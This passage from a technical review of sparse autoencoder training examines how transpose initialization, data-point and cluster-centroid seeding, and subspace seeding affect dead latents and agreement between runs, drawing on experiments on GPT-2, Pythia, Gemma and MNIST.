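For n features, the argument that such luck will produce a clear lead requires many more than n³ latents, which is well over a billion for 1,000 features. One reason is that the proof treats every latent as if it trained alone. In simulations, where latents do affect each other, Chen and colleagues recovered features with at most three times as many latents as features. In one setting, with 384 features and three per input, they used about a thousand latents, while the theory would require more than a million. The interaction between latents therefore makes recovery possible at a practical size, although it also makes the outcome depend on the starting point.

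The data must also be sparse, with each input containing only a few features, and the features must have non-negative coefficients and be reasonably strong when present. They must point in nearly perpendicular directions and rarely occur together. Chen and colleagues prove that the features are identifiable under these conditions. This means that any other dictionary that fits the data equally well and meets the same conditions contains essentially the same features, although their order and scale may differ and one feature may be split into several.

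The limit on co-occurrence is strict. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any other given feature must be well below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. In a simulation with 256 features, where 1/√n is about 6%, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached that level. With 32,768 features, the limit would be about 0.55%. Features of real text probably exceed it often, since features for court names and case citations would presumably occur in many of the same places. The 20 features in the synthetic plane break a different condition, because they can't all be nearly perpendicular.

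### When a better start can help

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, state the conditions for agreement between runs directly. Their theorem compares an SAE trained on a full dataset with one trained on a random fraction of it. As the dataset grows, the encoder and decoder directions of the two become identical up to reordering, provided that four conditions hold:

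- Both runs use the same architecture and the same objective.
- The average loss on each sample approaches the average loss on the whole population.
- Training gets ever closer to the lowest loss.
- All dictionaries with the lowest loss contain the same features, clearly separated from any alternative.

The proof is that both runs approach the lowest loss and only one set of features has that loss, so both must approach the same features. The starting point doesn't appear in the theorem because the third condition assumes that training succeeds wherever it begins.

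The same reasoning applies to runs that differ only in their initialization. Paulo and Belrose trained their runs with the same objective and the same data, so neither of the first two conditions can explain the 58% of latents without a counterpart. Either at least one run didn't reach the lowest loss, or more than one set of features reaches it or comes very close. We can't tell which of these happened from a low match rate alone, and both may happen in the same SAE.

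If the features are identifiable but some runs miss them, a better starting point can help. A run that starts inside the basin of attraction of the true features would learn them, so two such runs would learn the same features even if their starting points were drawn independently. Agreement between runs should then rise, and the loss should fall.

In the evenly filled plane, no start is better than another. Two runs with independent starts would match 76% of the time, however carefully a researcher chose each start, unless the method favoured the same rotation in both. Giving both runs the same start could raise this to 100% without changing the loss.

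The synthetic features in the plane fall between these two cases. The true features exist, and an analysis of the reconstruction errors can partly recover them, but using them didn't improve the reconstruction. Starting a run at the true features might therefore help it keep them, but the training loss wouldn't show that its features were better than any other run's.

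## Does starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose raise agreement?

Transpose initialization starts each encoder vector parallel to its own decoder atom, but the atoms still point in random directions, so no latent starts closer to a true feature. Two runs with independent starts therefore differ as much at step zero as they would without it. If transpose initialization raises agreement, it must do so by affecting training, and most of the evidence about that effect concerns dead latents.

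### A starting condition, not a constraint

The scheme sets E = sDᵀ before the first training step, where s is a positive number. Many papers call this "tied initialization", which is easy to confuse with tied weights, where the encoder stays equal to the decoder's transpose throughout training. Gao and colleagues point out that they tie the encoder and decoder only at the start.

Letting the encoder diverge from the decoder is useful because the best encoder vector for a feature usually isn't parallel to its atom. Suppose two features have atoms a1 = (1, 0) and a2 = (0.6, 0.8). If latent 1 uses a1 as its encoder vector, its activation on the second feature is 0.6. If it uses (1, −0.75), which is 37 degrees away from a1, its activation is still 1 on the first feature but 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 on the second. An SAE initialized with the transpose can learn this encoder vector, which tied weights would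 rule out.

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) compared tied weights with standard training on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. Tying reduced the number of dead latents but made reconstruction worse. Their compromise is to fix the dot product of each encoder vector with its atom at 1 throughout training. This would allow the vector (1, −0.75) in the example, whose dot product with a1 is 1.

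*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses an initialization similar to the transpose. The encoder starts as an approximate left inverse of the decoder D, so encoding Dz roughly recovers the activations z. The transpose also does this fairly well when z has few non-zero entries and the atoms are unit vectors in random directions, because each atom has a dot product of 1 with itself and close to 0 with most of the others.

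### Why a matched start keeps latents alive

Consider a latent with encoder vector e and unit-length atom a, and suppose it is the only one that fires on an input x. It adds (e·x)a to the reconstruction, which changes the squared error by

(e·x)² − 2(e·x)(a·x)

If e·x = 3 and a·x = 3, the change is 9 − 18 = −9, so the latent improves the reconstruction. If a·x is −1 instead, the change is 9 + 6 = +15, so the latent makes the reconstruction worse.

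A latent that fires with an activation of 3 reduces the error only if a·x is more than 1.5. When the encoder and decoder start from separate random draws, e·x gives no information about a·x. If a·x varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, it exceeds 1.5 only about 7% of the time, and the error rises by 9 on average. With a transpose start at s = 1, a·x equals e·x, so the error always falls by 9. For a single latent, the error falls whenever s is between 0 and 2.

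Gradient descent lowers the mismatched latent's activation by turning its encoder vector away from inputs like x. It also turns the atom towards x, so the latent can recover if the atom turns quickly enough. If the encoder vector turns away first, the latent fires on fewer and fewer inputs. Once it fires on none, it is dead and gets no gradient from the reconstruction error.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested how starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose affects the number of dead latents, which they defined as latents that hadn't fired for 10 million tokens. The SAEs had 2 million latents and were trained on GPT-2 with k = 32. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died. With the transpose start, an auxiliary loss for dead latents, or both, the number of dead latents generally fell during training after an early spike. Gao and colleagues credit most of the improvement to using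 both together. Their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 with both measures, had 7% dead latents.

They also compared initializations in SAEs with about 128,000 latents, where transpose initialization substantially lowered the reconstruction error. They didn't measure agreement between runs in either experiment, and a lower error doesn't imply more agreement. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, but the MMCS between TopK runs kept rising for more than a thousand epochs, to 0.73.

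### Scale and bias

The scale s matters more with many latents than in the single-latent calculation, because the latents' contributions add up. In an untrained ReLU SAE with d = 768, m = 32,768, unit-length random atoms, no biases and s = 1, about half of the latents fire on any input. The sum of their contributions points roughly along x but is about 21 times as long, and its length grows in proportion to m.

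Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a recipe with s = 1 and short atoms, typically about 0.1 long. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, but the error at the start grew with the number of latents, and the team expected this to cause trouble in very large SAEs. The revised recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) starts the encoder at

E = (d/m)Dᵀ

The factor d/m cancels the growth with m, which is presumably why the team added it.

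The 2025 recipe also sets the encoder biases from data. It chooses each latent's bias so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/m of a sample of inputs, where m is the number of latents. About 10,000 latents then fire on each input. In an SAE with a million latents, each would start by firing on 1% of inputs. Anthropic considers this important for avoiding dead latents. The recipe also includes a small penalty on latents that don't fire, which Anthropic found extremely helpful for the same purpose. Anthropic didn't test every choice separately, so we can't tell how much the transpose contributes.

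A transpose start doesn't prevent the early deaths caused by uneven variance in the activations, because some encoder vectors are favoured whether or not they match their atoms. For most models, *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* recommends starting the SAE's bias b at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to them. Gao and colleagues also started b there.

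The transpose also makes sense only if the SAE reconstructs the activations it reads. A transcoder is a similar network, but it reads one set of activations and predicts another, such as the input and output of an MLP. Its encoder vectors and decoder atoms belong to different spaces, so making them parallel has no particular meaning. For transcoders, Anthropic draws the encoder separately at random, and OpenMOSS recommends in its training library's documentation that the transpose option be turned off.

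### What happens to agreement

Transpose initialization isn't enough to make runs agree. Paulo and Belrose used it in every run and found that runs shared only 42% of their latents. Lim and colleagues combined it with the auxiliary loss, and agreement still collapsed at k = 256.

These results don't show whether agreement would have been lower without the transpose start. Testing this would require training several autoencoders with a transpose start and several with separately drawn encoders, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the agreement within each group. There appears to be no such published comparison on language-model activations.

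The nearest is a small experiment on images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Jedryszek and Crook ran it for *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, mainly to test the effect of penalizing large weights. Their SAEs had 1,568 latents and read the 784 pixel values of each image directly. They trained three seeds in each of six settings, with no weight penalty, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1), or one on their squares (L2):

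| Weight penalty | Start and decoder | Latents with a decoder match above 0.7 | Live latents that pass the strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Separate random encoder | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| None | Transpose start, unit-length atoms | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| L1 | Separate random encoder | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| L1 | Transpose start, unit-length atoms | 51.6% | 14.1% |
| L2 | Separate random encoder | 7.4% | 2.9% |
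| L2 | Transpose start, unit-length atoms | 42.9% | 22.5% |

Agreement was higher with the transpose start under every penalty. But those runs also kept each atom at length 1 throughout training, and the others apparently didn't, so either change could be responsible. The paper's text and row labels mention the length constraint only for the runs with a transpose start, while the table's caption applies it to all six settings. If the caption is right, the start alone accounts for the difference. Even then, the evidence comes from three seeds on tiny images, whose pixels are very different from a language model's activations.

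### How dead latents limit agreement

Even without a direct test, we can work out how much a reduction in dead latents could raise agreement. With independent starts, a dead latent stays at or near a random direction, so it has practically no chance of a close match in another run. If 20% of the latents in each run are dead, at most 80% can be shared. (With a shared start, dead latents can have the opposite effect, because two that never moved will match each other.)

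The ceiling shows only what is possible. The actual share also depends on how often the live latents match:

shared fraction = live fraction × share of live latents that match

In Lim and colleagues' runs with k = 256, 69.3% of latents never fired, so at most about 31% could be stable. Only 21.4% fired often enough to count as live in their analysis, and about 16% of those were stable, or 3.4% of all latents. If every latent had been live and equally likely to be stable, the stable share would have been 16%, still far below the 64% at k = 64. Dead latents explain even less of the smaller fall in the stable share between k = 64 and k = 128, because the dead share rose only from 0.17% to 1.4%.

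This calculation assumes that revived latents would recur across runs as often as the others, which might not be true. A latent that barely stays alive during training may learn something rare or specific to its run. Reviving such latents would then lower the share of live latents that match, even though it would raise the ceiling on agreement.

SAEs with no dead latents can still disagree. *Beyond SAEs* compares five types of SAE trained on the image model DINOv2, with about 32 active latents per input and four times as many latents as dimensions. None had any dead latents, but the average cosine between matched atoms ranged from 0.67 to 0.90. The Matryoshka SAE, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one, scored lowest, and the TopK SAE scored highest. Preventing dead latents through transpose initialization can therefore remove a limit on agreement when many latents would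 otherwise die, but it can do little when almost all of them would survive anyway.

### Matching the encoder as well

The strict shared-latent fraction counts a latent only if both its encoder vector and its decoder atom match across runs, so it also depends on how closely the encoder vector aligns with the atom within each run. Suppose a latent's atoms in two runs are 20 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.94. If each encoder vector is within 10 degrees of its own atom, the encoder vectors can be at most 40 degrees apart, which meets the cosine threshold of 0.7 (45.6 degrees). If each is 30 degrees from its atom, they can be as much as 80 degrees apart, and the latent may fail the strict test even though its atoms match closely.

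Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose sets this angle to zero, but training can widen it. Brzozowski and Chung measured the dot product between each encoder vector and its atom in public SAEs for Pythia 70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. In all of them, the values formed two groups, one near 1 and one near 0. In a separate set of Pythia SAEs, latents with higher values tended to have closer counterparts in a larger SAE, with a correlation of 0.65.

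When Brzozowski and Chung held the dot product at 1 throughout training, runs with different seeds agreed more. They used TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents and k = 20, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The gap in MMCS appeared early and lasted until the end. They think the constraint removes some of the freedom that lets runs with different seeds learn different dictionaries. However, their method also reduced dead latents to almost none, and MMCS averages over all latents, so part of the gain may come from having fewer dead ones. Because the constraint was permanent, the experiment also doesn't show that a matched start alone has the same effect.

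The MNIST results suggest one reason a matched start may not be enough. Without a weight penalty, 48.3% of latents in the transpose-start runs had a close decoder match, but only 1.7% passed the strict test. Each gradient step changes an encoder vector by a multiple of the input, so the vector keeps its random initial weights at pixels that are always blank. Training does remove the decoder vector's weights at those pixels, because they would add ink where the image has none.

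The random part left in an encoder vector can hide real agreement. If it is as long as the learned part, two runs that learned the same thing will have an encoder cosine of only about 0.5. A weight penalty shrinks the random part towards zero. This fits the L2 result on MNIST, where strict agreement rose to 22.5% although slightly fewer latents had a close decoder match. Jedryszek and Crook don't test this explanation, and near-duplicate latents within a run could also make the encoder and decoder matchings disagree.

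### Penalty or start?

Jedryszek and Crook then tried the L2 penalty on a language model. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 3 of Pythia 70M, using three seeds and values of k from 40 to 320. The loss was

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²)

where ‖E‖² and ‖D‖² are the sums of the squared weights and λ was either 0 or 0.0001. Every run had a transpose start and unit-length atoms. Since the atoms couldn't shrink, ‖D‖² was constant and the penalty affected only the encoder.

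Agreement looks much higher with the penalty. Among live latents, the share that passed the strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%, the share with a decoder match above 0.7 rose from under 10% to about 50%, and the MMCS rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7. The initialization can't explain the difference, because it was the same with and without the penalty. But the penalty may need a transpose start to work this well. On MNIST, L2 raised strict agreement to 22.5% with the transpose start and unit-length atoms, but to only 2.9% without them.

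The percentages also have different denominators. Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as live if its encoder vector and atom have a cosine above 0.1. At k = 40, all 16,384 latents were live in an ordinary SAE, but only 1,699 were in one trained with the penalty, because most of the others had shrunk to zero. The ordinary SAE therefore had fewer than about 330 shared latents (under 2% of 16,384), and the penalized one had about 600 (35% of 1,699). The number of shared latents roughly doubled, or somewhat more, while their share of live latents rose more than tenfold.

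Much of the gain may therefore come from having a smaller dictionary. Jedryszek and Crook suspect this, and think an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would probably learn similar features. They didn't train one, so the penalty's effect beyond shrinking the dictionary is unknown.

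## Does seeding the decoder from data samples or cluster centroids raise agreement?

Transpose initialization leaves the decoder atoms pointing in random directions. Data seeding instead builds the initial atoms from the model's activations. This might raise agreement, because two runs would start in the same parts of activation space even if each drew its own data.

No published study appears to have tested whether seeding the decoder this way raises agreement between runs of ordinary SAEs. Researchers have measured how seeding affects reconstruction error, sparsity, dead latents and the recovery of known features, so we have to infer its effect on agreement from those results and from the geometry of the starting atoms.

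### Starting from activation vectors

Anthropic introduced Data Point Initialization in October 2025. For an SAE with m latents, the steps are:

1. Draw m activation vectors at random from the data.
2. Compute their mean μ and subtract it from each vector.
3. Draw a random vector r for each latent and blend it with the centred activation: w = s(x − μ) + (1 − s)r.
4. Use the m blended vectors as the rows of the encoder E.
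5. Set the decoder D to the transpose of E.

The initialization ranges from pure noise at s = 0 to pure data at s = 1. The rationale is that activations don't spread evenly in all directions, so latents should start where the data is dense.

OSU NLP Group's *Datapoint Initialization*, a guide to the method, adds that each latent starts with a patch of inputs on which it "wins" and so receives some gradient. This holds in a TopK SAE if s = 1, all encoder vectors have the same length, and the SAE subtracts μ from its inputs. Among vectors of that length, the one parallel to x − μ has the largest dot product with it, so every latent ranks first on its own seed point. A latent with a random encoder vector may not reach the top k on any input.

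Anthropic used s = 0.8 for SAEs. In its largest SAE, which had about 524,000 latents, seeding lowered the average number of active latents by about 17% and the squared reconstruction error by about 4%. For crosscoders, which learn one set of latents for several layers at once, it used s = 0.4, and the reductions were only about 1% and 2.3%. The activations came from a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that had only been through pretraining. Anthropic presents the results as preliminary and does not report the spread between random seeds or the agreement between runs.

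The drop in active latents would complicate a test of agreement. Agreement between TopK SAE runs falls as k rises, so seeded runs might show higher agreement just because they are sparser. A fair comparison would have to hold sparsity fixed.

The blend s is also harder to interpret than it looks. If x − μ and r are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the blend and the centred data point is

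s / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

If x − μ and r have equal length, the cosine with x − μ is 0.97 for s = 0.8 and 0.55 for s = 0.4. But if x − μ is ten times as long as r, even s = 0.4 gives a cosine of 0.99. The same s can therefore produce almost pure data in one setup and mostly noise in another, depending on how the researcher scales the activations. This may partly explain why Anthropic's two values differ. OSU NLP Group concludes from that difference that no single value suits every case.

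### Why the mean has to come off first

Suppose a researcher skips step 2 and uses raw activations as atoms. Two activations drawn independently share the mean μ but vary around it separately, so their average dot product is ‖μ‖². Their squared lengths average ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖², where ‖σ‖² is the total variance over all dimensions. The cosine between them is therefore about

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖²) = γ² / (1 + γ²), with γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

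*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* introduced the ratio γ to predict dead latents, but it also gives the similarity of raw seeds:

| γ | Average cosine of two raw activations | Where such values occur |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | |
| 1 | 0.50 | GPT-2 is below this |
| 1.53 | 0.70 | |
| 2 | 0.80 | |
| 8 | 0.98 | Layer 24 of ESM3, a protein model |
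| 15 | 0.996 | AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures |

At γ = 2, any atom in one run would have a cosine of about 0.8 with any atom in another. Most latents would pass the usual threshold of 0.7 before the first training step, even though the two runs drew unrelated data. The study computes γ after rescaling each activation to a common length, which is also the right version for the formula because cosines don't depend on length. Without the rescaling, a few very long activations inflate ‖σ‖ and understate γ by a median factor of 2.5 across the layers of GPT-2.

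The mean offset also harms training. For a random encoder vector w, the input to the latent splits into two parts:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first part, w·μ, is the same for every input. Across latents, it varies γ times as much as the second part varies across inputs. If it is negative enough, no input can make the latent fire. The study estimates the share of such latents in an untrained SAE as Φ(−C/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs. That gives 2% at γ = 2 and 30% at γ = 8. In a TopK SAE, many more latents die because those with a large positive w·μ are selected on every input.

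Centring the activations removes the first part. It reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start from 83% to almost none on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. On artificial data with γ = 40, it also raised the MMCS between learned atoms and true features from 0.38 to 0.97. This MMCS measures how well an SAE recovers the true features, not how well two runs agree.

Raw seeds would cause a different problem from random vectors. They all point partly in the direction of the mean activation μ, so nearly every latent would respond to nearly every input. Subtracting μ from the seeds isn't enough to prevent this, because the encoder's input must also be centred. The simplest solution is to initialize the SAE's offset b to μ as well.

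The choice of centre matters for some models. In four of the study's 19 models, a few tokens with very large activations pull the mean away from the typical activation. In three of those four, centring on the mean left 88% to 92% of latents dead at the start, while centring on the geometric median left none dead. Data Point Initialization subtracts the mean, so on such a model its seeds would still share the difference between the mean and the typical activation, which could make them look alike.

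Some researchers instead standardize activations by subtracting the mean and then dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. This also removes the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung point out that the division depends on the coordinate system in which a language model's weights are stored, which is arbitrary for the residual stream.

Centring doesn't make data seeds as dissimilar as random vectors. The average cosine between two centred activations is about zero, but individual cosines vary more when a few directions hold most of the variance. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions, the activations behave roughly as if they had

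n = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

dimensions. For n = 100, the best match among 32,768 independent seeds would have a cosine of about 0.44, compared with 0.16 for random vectors in 768 dimensions.

Repeated words produce near-duplicate seeds. In early layers, where an activation still depends mostly on the current token, a word that makes up 4% of the text would supply about 1,300 of the 32,768 seeds in every run. Two seeded runs would therefore share some atoms before training starts.

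### How close a data point is to a feature

Seeding SAEs with data predates Anthropic's recipe, as Anthropic acknowledged in a later edit. Peigné's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly* tested it on artificial 128-dimensional data with 256, 512 or 1,024 known features, using SAEs with as many latents as features. It compared two random starts with two data-based ones. One random start used orthogonal initialization, which makes the starting directions as close to perpendicular as possible. One data-based start used raw samples, and the other used the directions that a singular value decomposition (SVD) found in a sample.

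Before training, the MMCS between the true features and the atoms was above 0.60 with raw samples and below 0.30 with the orthogonal start. Runs started from raw samples reached an MMCS of 0.95 sooner on average with 256 and 1,024 features, but not with 512. From 0.95 to 0.99, however, the orthogonal start was faster every time.

Peigné suspects that rare features explain this, because a random sample may miss them or contain them only alongside more common ones. A feature that is present in a fraction p of activations is absent from all m seeds with probability

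(1 − p)^m ≈ e^(−pm)

With 256 activations as seeds, a feature present in 0.5% of activations would be missing 28% of the time. Real SAEs have far more latents, so this is a smaller problem. In the GPT-2 runs of Gerasimov and colleagues, the average unstable latent fired on 0.18% of tokens, so a sample of 16,384 activations would contain about 29 on which it fires. Only much rarer features would often be missing. A feature present in 0.001% of activations would be absent from 85% of samples of that size, and two independent samples would rarely both contain it.

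The second part of Peigné's explanation matters more for language models. If an activation is the sum of k nearly perpendicular features of equal strength, its cosine with each of them is about 1/√k. This is 0.58 for k = 3, close to the starting MMCS in the toy experiments, but only 0.125 for k = 64.

Many of the activations in a seeded dictionary contain any given feature, and one of them will by chance be somewhat closer to it than the rest. In 768 dimensions, with 16,384 seeds each containing 64 equally common features, the closest seed to a feature would have a cosine of about 0.2 with it, compared with about 0.16 for the closest of 16,384 random atoms. The best data seed is therefore hardly closer to a typical feature than the best random vector is, and adding noise reduces the difference further.

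Real features differ in strength, and seeding should help most with those that dominate at least some activations. A feature that accounts for a quarter of an activation's squared length has a cosine of 0.5 with it, far higher than a random start would provide. For other features, the seed mainly determines which combination of features a latent starts with, and training still has to separate them.

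### Starting from cluster centroids

K-means replaces many activations with a smaller set of averages. To get one centroid per latent, a researcher would:

1. Collect a large sample of activations and centre it.
2. Choose m starting centres, usually at random from the sample.
3. Assign each activation to its nearest centre.
4. Move each centre to the mean of the activations assigned to it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the groups stop changing.
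6. Use the m centres as the starting decoder atoms.

Brzozowski and Chung grouped 500,000 activations from Pythia 160M into 4,096 clusters in this way, or about 122 activations per cluster.

Like SAE training, k-means minimizes a loss with many local minima, and the centroids it finds depend on the random choice in step 2. If each run clusters its own sample with its own seed, the centroids will differ, especially in regions where the data has no natural clusters.

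Averaging brings a centroid closer to the features that its cluster's members share. Suppose each activation has 64 equally strong features, and the 122 members of a cluster share 16 of them. The other 48 differ from member to member, so they almost cancel out in the average. The centroid then has a cosine of about 0.25 with each shared feature, twice that of a single activation. The cosine would be about 0.8 if the members shared exactly one feature, but k-means is unlikely to form such a cluster. If each feature has strength 1, two activations with no features in common have a squared distance of 128, and sharing one feature reduces it only to 126. K-means therefore groups activations that share many features, and its centroids point towards combinations of those features.

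K-means also favours common inputs. It minimizes the total squared distance from activations to their nearest centroids, so it places more centroids where there are more activations. A rare feature gets its own centroid only if it moves activations far enough that a centroid there lowers the total more than one placed elsewhere. Two runs would probably find similar centroids in dense, well-separated clusters, but their centroids would reflect rare features less than the original samples did.

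Peigné used clustering for the opposite purpose, to expose rare features. Peigné picked one activation from each cluster and subtracted the cluster's centroid from it, leaving whatever set that activation apart. These remainders replaced between 0.1% and 20% of the raw seeds. Another variant subtracted the average of a whole batch, and a third picked activations far from their neighbours.

With 512 true features, the centroid variant at 5% reached an MMCS of 0.99 about 10% sooner than the orthogonal start. With 256 features, it beat raw samples at 5%, 10% and 20% but not at 15%. Peigné calls these results inconclusive and suggests that the number of clusters may not have matched the real groups in the data. The gain would probably shrink if more features were active at once. If the centroid removes one of three active features, the cosine with each of the others rises from 0.58 to 0.71. If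 it removes 16 of 64, the cosine rises only from 0.125 to 0.144.

Researchers have long used clusters and data samples to initialize dictionaries. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) describe k-means as a special case of dictionary learning in which each input uses exactly one atom with a coefficient of 1. They trace K-SVD, a 2006 method, back to k-means. K-SVD is a form of alternating minimization that updates the atoms one at a time. To update an atom, it takes the inputs that use that atom, subtracts the contributions of all other atoms, and fits a single direction to what remains. Practitioners often initialize K-SVD with randomly chosen data samples.

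K-SVD benefits immediately from good starting atoms because it searches for each input's coefficients separately. In an SAE, even if the decoder starts at the true features, the transposed encoder makes errors wherever features overlap, and training on those errors can move the atoms away from the true features.

### Seeding a subspace instead of directions

A milder scheme uses the data only to choose the subspace in which the atoms start. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) developed it for attention outputs, which have an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. A random encoder vector therefore has much of its length in directions along which attention outputs vary little.

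Active Subspace Initialization works as follows:

1. Collect activations and subtract their mean.
2. Use SVD to find the r perpendicular directions with the most variance, and collect them as the columns of a matrix V.
3. Draw a random decoder D.
4. Project every atom onto the subspace by replacing D with VVᵀD.
5. Set the encoder to the decoder's transpose.

Wang and colleagues used r = 768 on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 dimensions, 32,768 latents and k = 50. An ordinary TopK SAE ended with about 16,100 dead latents, one with the auxiliary loss for dead latents had 55, and one with subspace seeding had 4. Subspace seeding also gave the lowest reconstruction error. A random subspace made all results worse, so the improvement depends on choosing the right directions.

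With a million latents, subspace seeding left more dead latents than the auxiliary loss did. Wang and colleagues reduced the dead share from 87% to below 1% only by adding SparseAdam, an optimizer that skips updates to inactive latents. Subspace seeding also made little difference on the residual stream, which most of the agreement studies examined.

This scheme starts every run in nearly the same subspace, because the main directions of variance hardly depend on the sample. When Wang and colleagues repeated the SVD on five separate samples of 10 million tokens, no singular value had a standard deviation above about 0.5% of its mean. But each run draws its own random atoms inside the subspace. Restricting the atoms from 4,096 dimensions to 768 raises the cosine of the best chance match from 0.07 to 0.16, which is still far below any useful threshold.

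Subspace seeding could raise agreement by preventing dead latents. If 16,100 of 32,768 latents are dead in each run, at most 51% can be shared, but if only 4 are dead, nearly all can be. The auxiliary loss already allows more than 99% to be shared, so subspace seeding would raise that limit only negligibly.

Seeding is less likely to make the live latents agree. In the GPT-2 runs of Gerasimov and colleagues, the unstable atoms already shared a broad subspace despite their random starts. Starting runs in such a subspace wouldn't determine which atoms they learn within it.

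Wang and colleagues trained 15 SAEs with different seeds for each of the three methods, but used them to compare the methods on dead latents, reconstruction error and the language model's loss. Matching latents within each group of 15 would show how subspace seeding affects agreement, and would require no new training.

### Constraints that last through training

In all of these schemes, the data affects only the starting weights, and training can then move the atoms anywhere. Fel and colleagues proposed a stronger use of data in archetypal SAEs. They write the dictionary as

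D = WA

where the rows of A are data points and the rows of D are the atoms. The entries of W can't be negative, and each row of W sums to 1. Every atom is therefore a weighted average of data points, and stays one throughout training. A relaxed version lets each atom move a limited distance away from such an average. In practice, a smaller set of k-means centroids usually takes the place of the full dataset.

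Fel and colleagues found that ordinary TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 had a mean matched cosine of only about 0.5 across seeds, while archetypal SAEs agreed about as well as classical dictionary learning methods. But the archetypal runs reused the same centroids, so they started from identical atoms, and the result doesn't show how well runs would agree if each drew its own centroids. Brzozowski and Chung also found that the public code doesn't centre or standardize the activations, although the paper describes standardization, so the mean offset may have raised the similarity as well.

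To isolate the constraint's effect, Brzozowski and Chung gave each archetypal run on Pythia 160M its own random mixture of the same centroids. The data was centred, and the dictionaries started with an MMCS of about 0.12. After 50 million tokens, their MMCS was about 0.65, compared with about 0.83 for ordinary TopK runs with random starts. Keeping the atoms close to the data slowed the runs' convergence, at least with 4,096 latents on one layer. This is evidence against the constraint, but it is little evidence about data seeding, which would leave the atoms free to move after the first step.

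### Reasons to expect more agreement

Data seeding could raise agreement most directly by keeping latents alive, as subspace seeding does. On models such as GPT-2, it can keep few additional latents alive because centring and the auxiliary loss already do this for most of them.

Independent samples from the same data also cover the same regions. If an atom in one run starts near a dense cluster, an atom in another run probably does too, and both may need only small adjustments to reach the same feature. Brzozowski and Chung suggest a similar explanation for why k-means centroids made runs less sensitive to the order of the data. But the runs in that experiment shared their centroids, so the result doesn't show that separate sets of centroids would lead to the same features.

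If seeding helps an SAE find the true features, agreement between runs should also rise. *Beyond SAEs* compared several methods on 16 kinds of artificial data with known atoms. Methods whose atoms matched the true ones better also agreed more between random seeds, with a correlation of 0.90. A TopK SAE recovered 3,072 equally common atoms almost perfectly, with a mean matched cosine of 0.98, but with 12,288 atoms the cosine was 0.18, barely above chance. That leaves much more room for a better initialization to help with 12,288 atoms than with 3,072, but nobody has tested whether seeding from data would help.

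The same study suggests that the encoder may be the bigger obstacle. Its own method, which recovered the atoms almost perfectly in all 16 settings, replaces the encoder with a separate optimization of the coefficients for each input. The method also corrects the size of the coefficients and makes similar atoms less likely to fire together. Data seeding leaves the ordinary encoder in place after the first step.

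### Reasons to expect no change, or less agreement

A better initialization may speed up training without changing the result. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compared a trained TopK SAE's decoder with a random dictionary as starting points for a classical form of dictionary learning on artificial data. Before any further training, the SAE decoder scored 0.87 for recovery of the true variables and the random dictionary scored 0.30. The SAE decoder reached 0.94 within five rounds and the random dictionary needed about 50, but both ended at the same level. If SAE training behaved like this, seeded runs would agree more than randomly initialized runs early in training and about as much at the end. In Peigné's experiments, the random start even overtook the raw samples.

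Training can also gradually erase the effect of the initialization. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), two SAEs with 16,384 latents began with identical weights but saw the data in different orders. After 200 million activations, only 30% of the atoms in one had a counterpart in the other with an absolute cosine above 0.9, compared with 20% and rising for runs with independent starts. Decoders seeded from two independent data samples start out much less similar than identical ones, so their similarity may not last either. Wang and colleagues saw a similar loss when they began training with many active latents and reduced the number later. The atoms drifted out of the seeded subspace, and most of the benefit disappeared.

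Seeding each run independently can't raise agreement where the data has no preferred directions, as in the evenly filled plane. Elsewhere, it could lower agreement. A random atom reconstructs almost nothing at first, so moving it can greatly reduce the loss. An atom seeded with an activation already reconstructs that activation and others like it, so it may stay near that mixture of features. This persistence keeps runs alike when they share seeds, but it would keep independently seeded runs apart.

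Rare features add to the risk that seeding lowers agreement. Two samples of activations will contain different rare contexts, and a seeded latent may survive by specializing in one of them. With a random start, the same latent might have died or learned a more common feature. Seeding would then reduce the number of dead latents and improve reconstruction, but a smaller share of the live latents would recur across runs.

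Which effect dominates probably depends on the activations. Seeding most plausibly raises agreement on attention outputs and other data where random initialization leaves many latents dead, if the comparison run has no other protection against dead latents. On the centred residual stream of an ordinary language model, most latents survive without seeding, and each activation mixes dozens of features. Seeding with independent samples should change agreement much less there, and could raise or lower it.

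## What happens when runs share the same starting weights?

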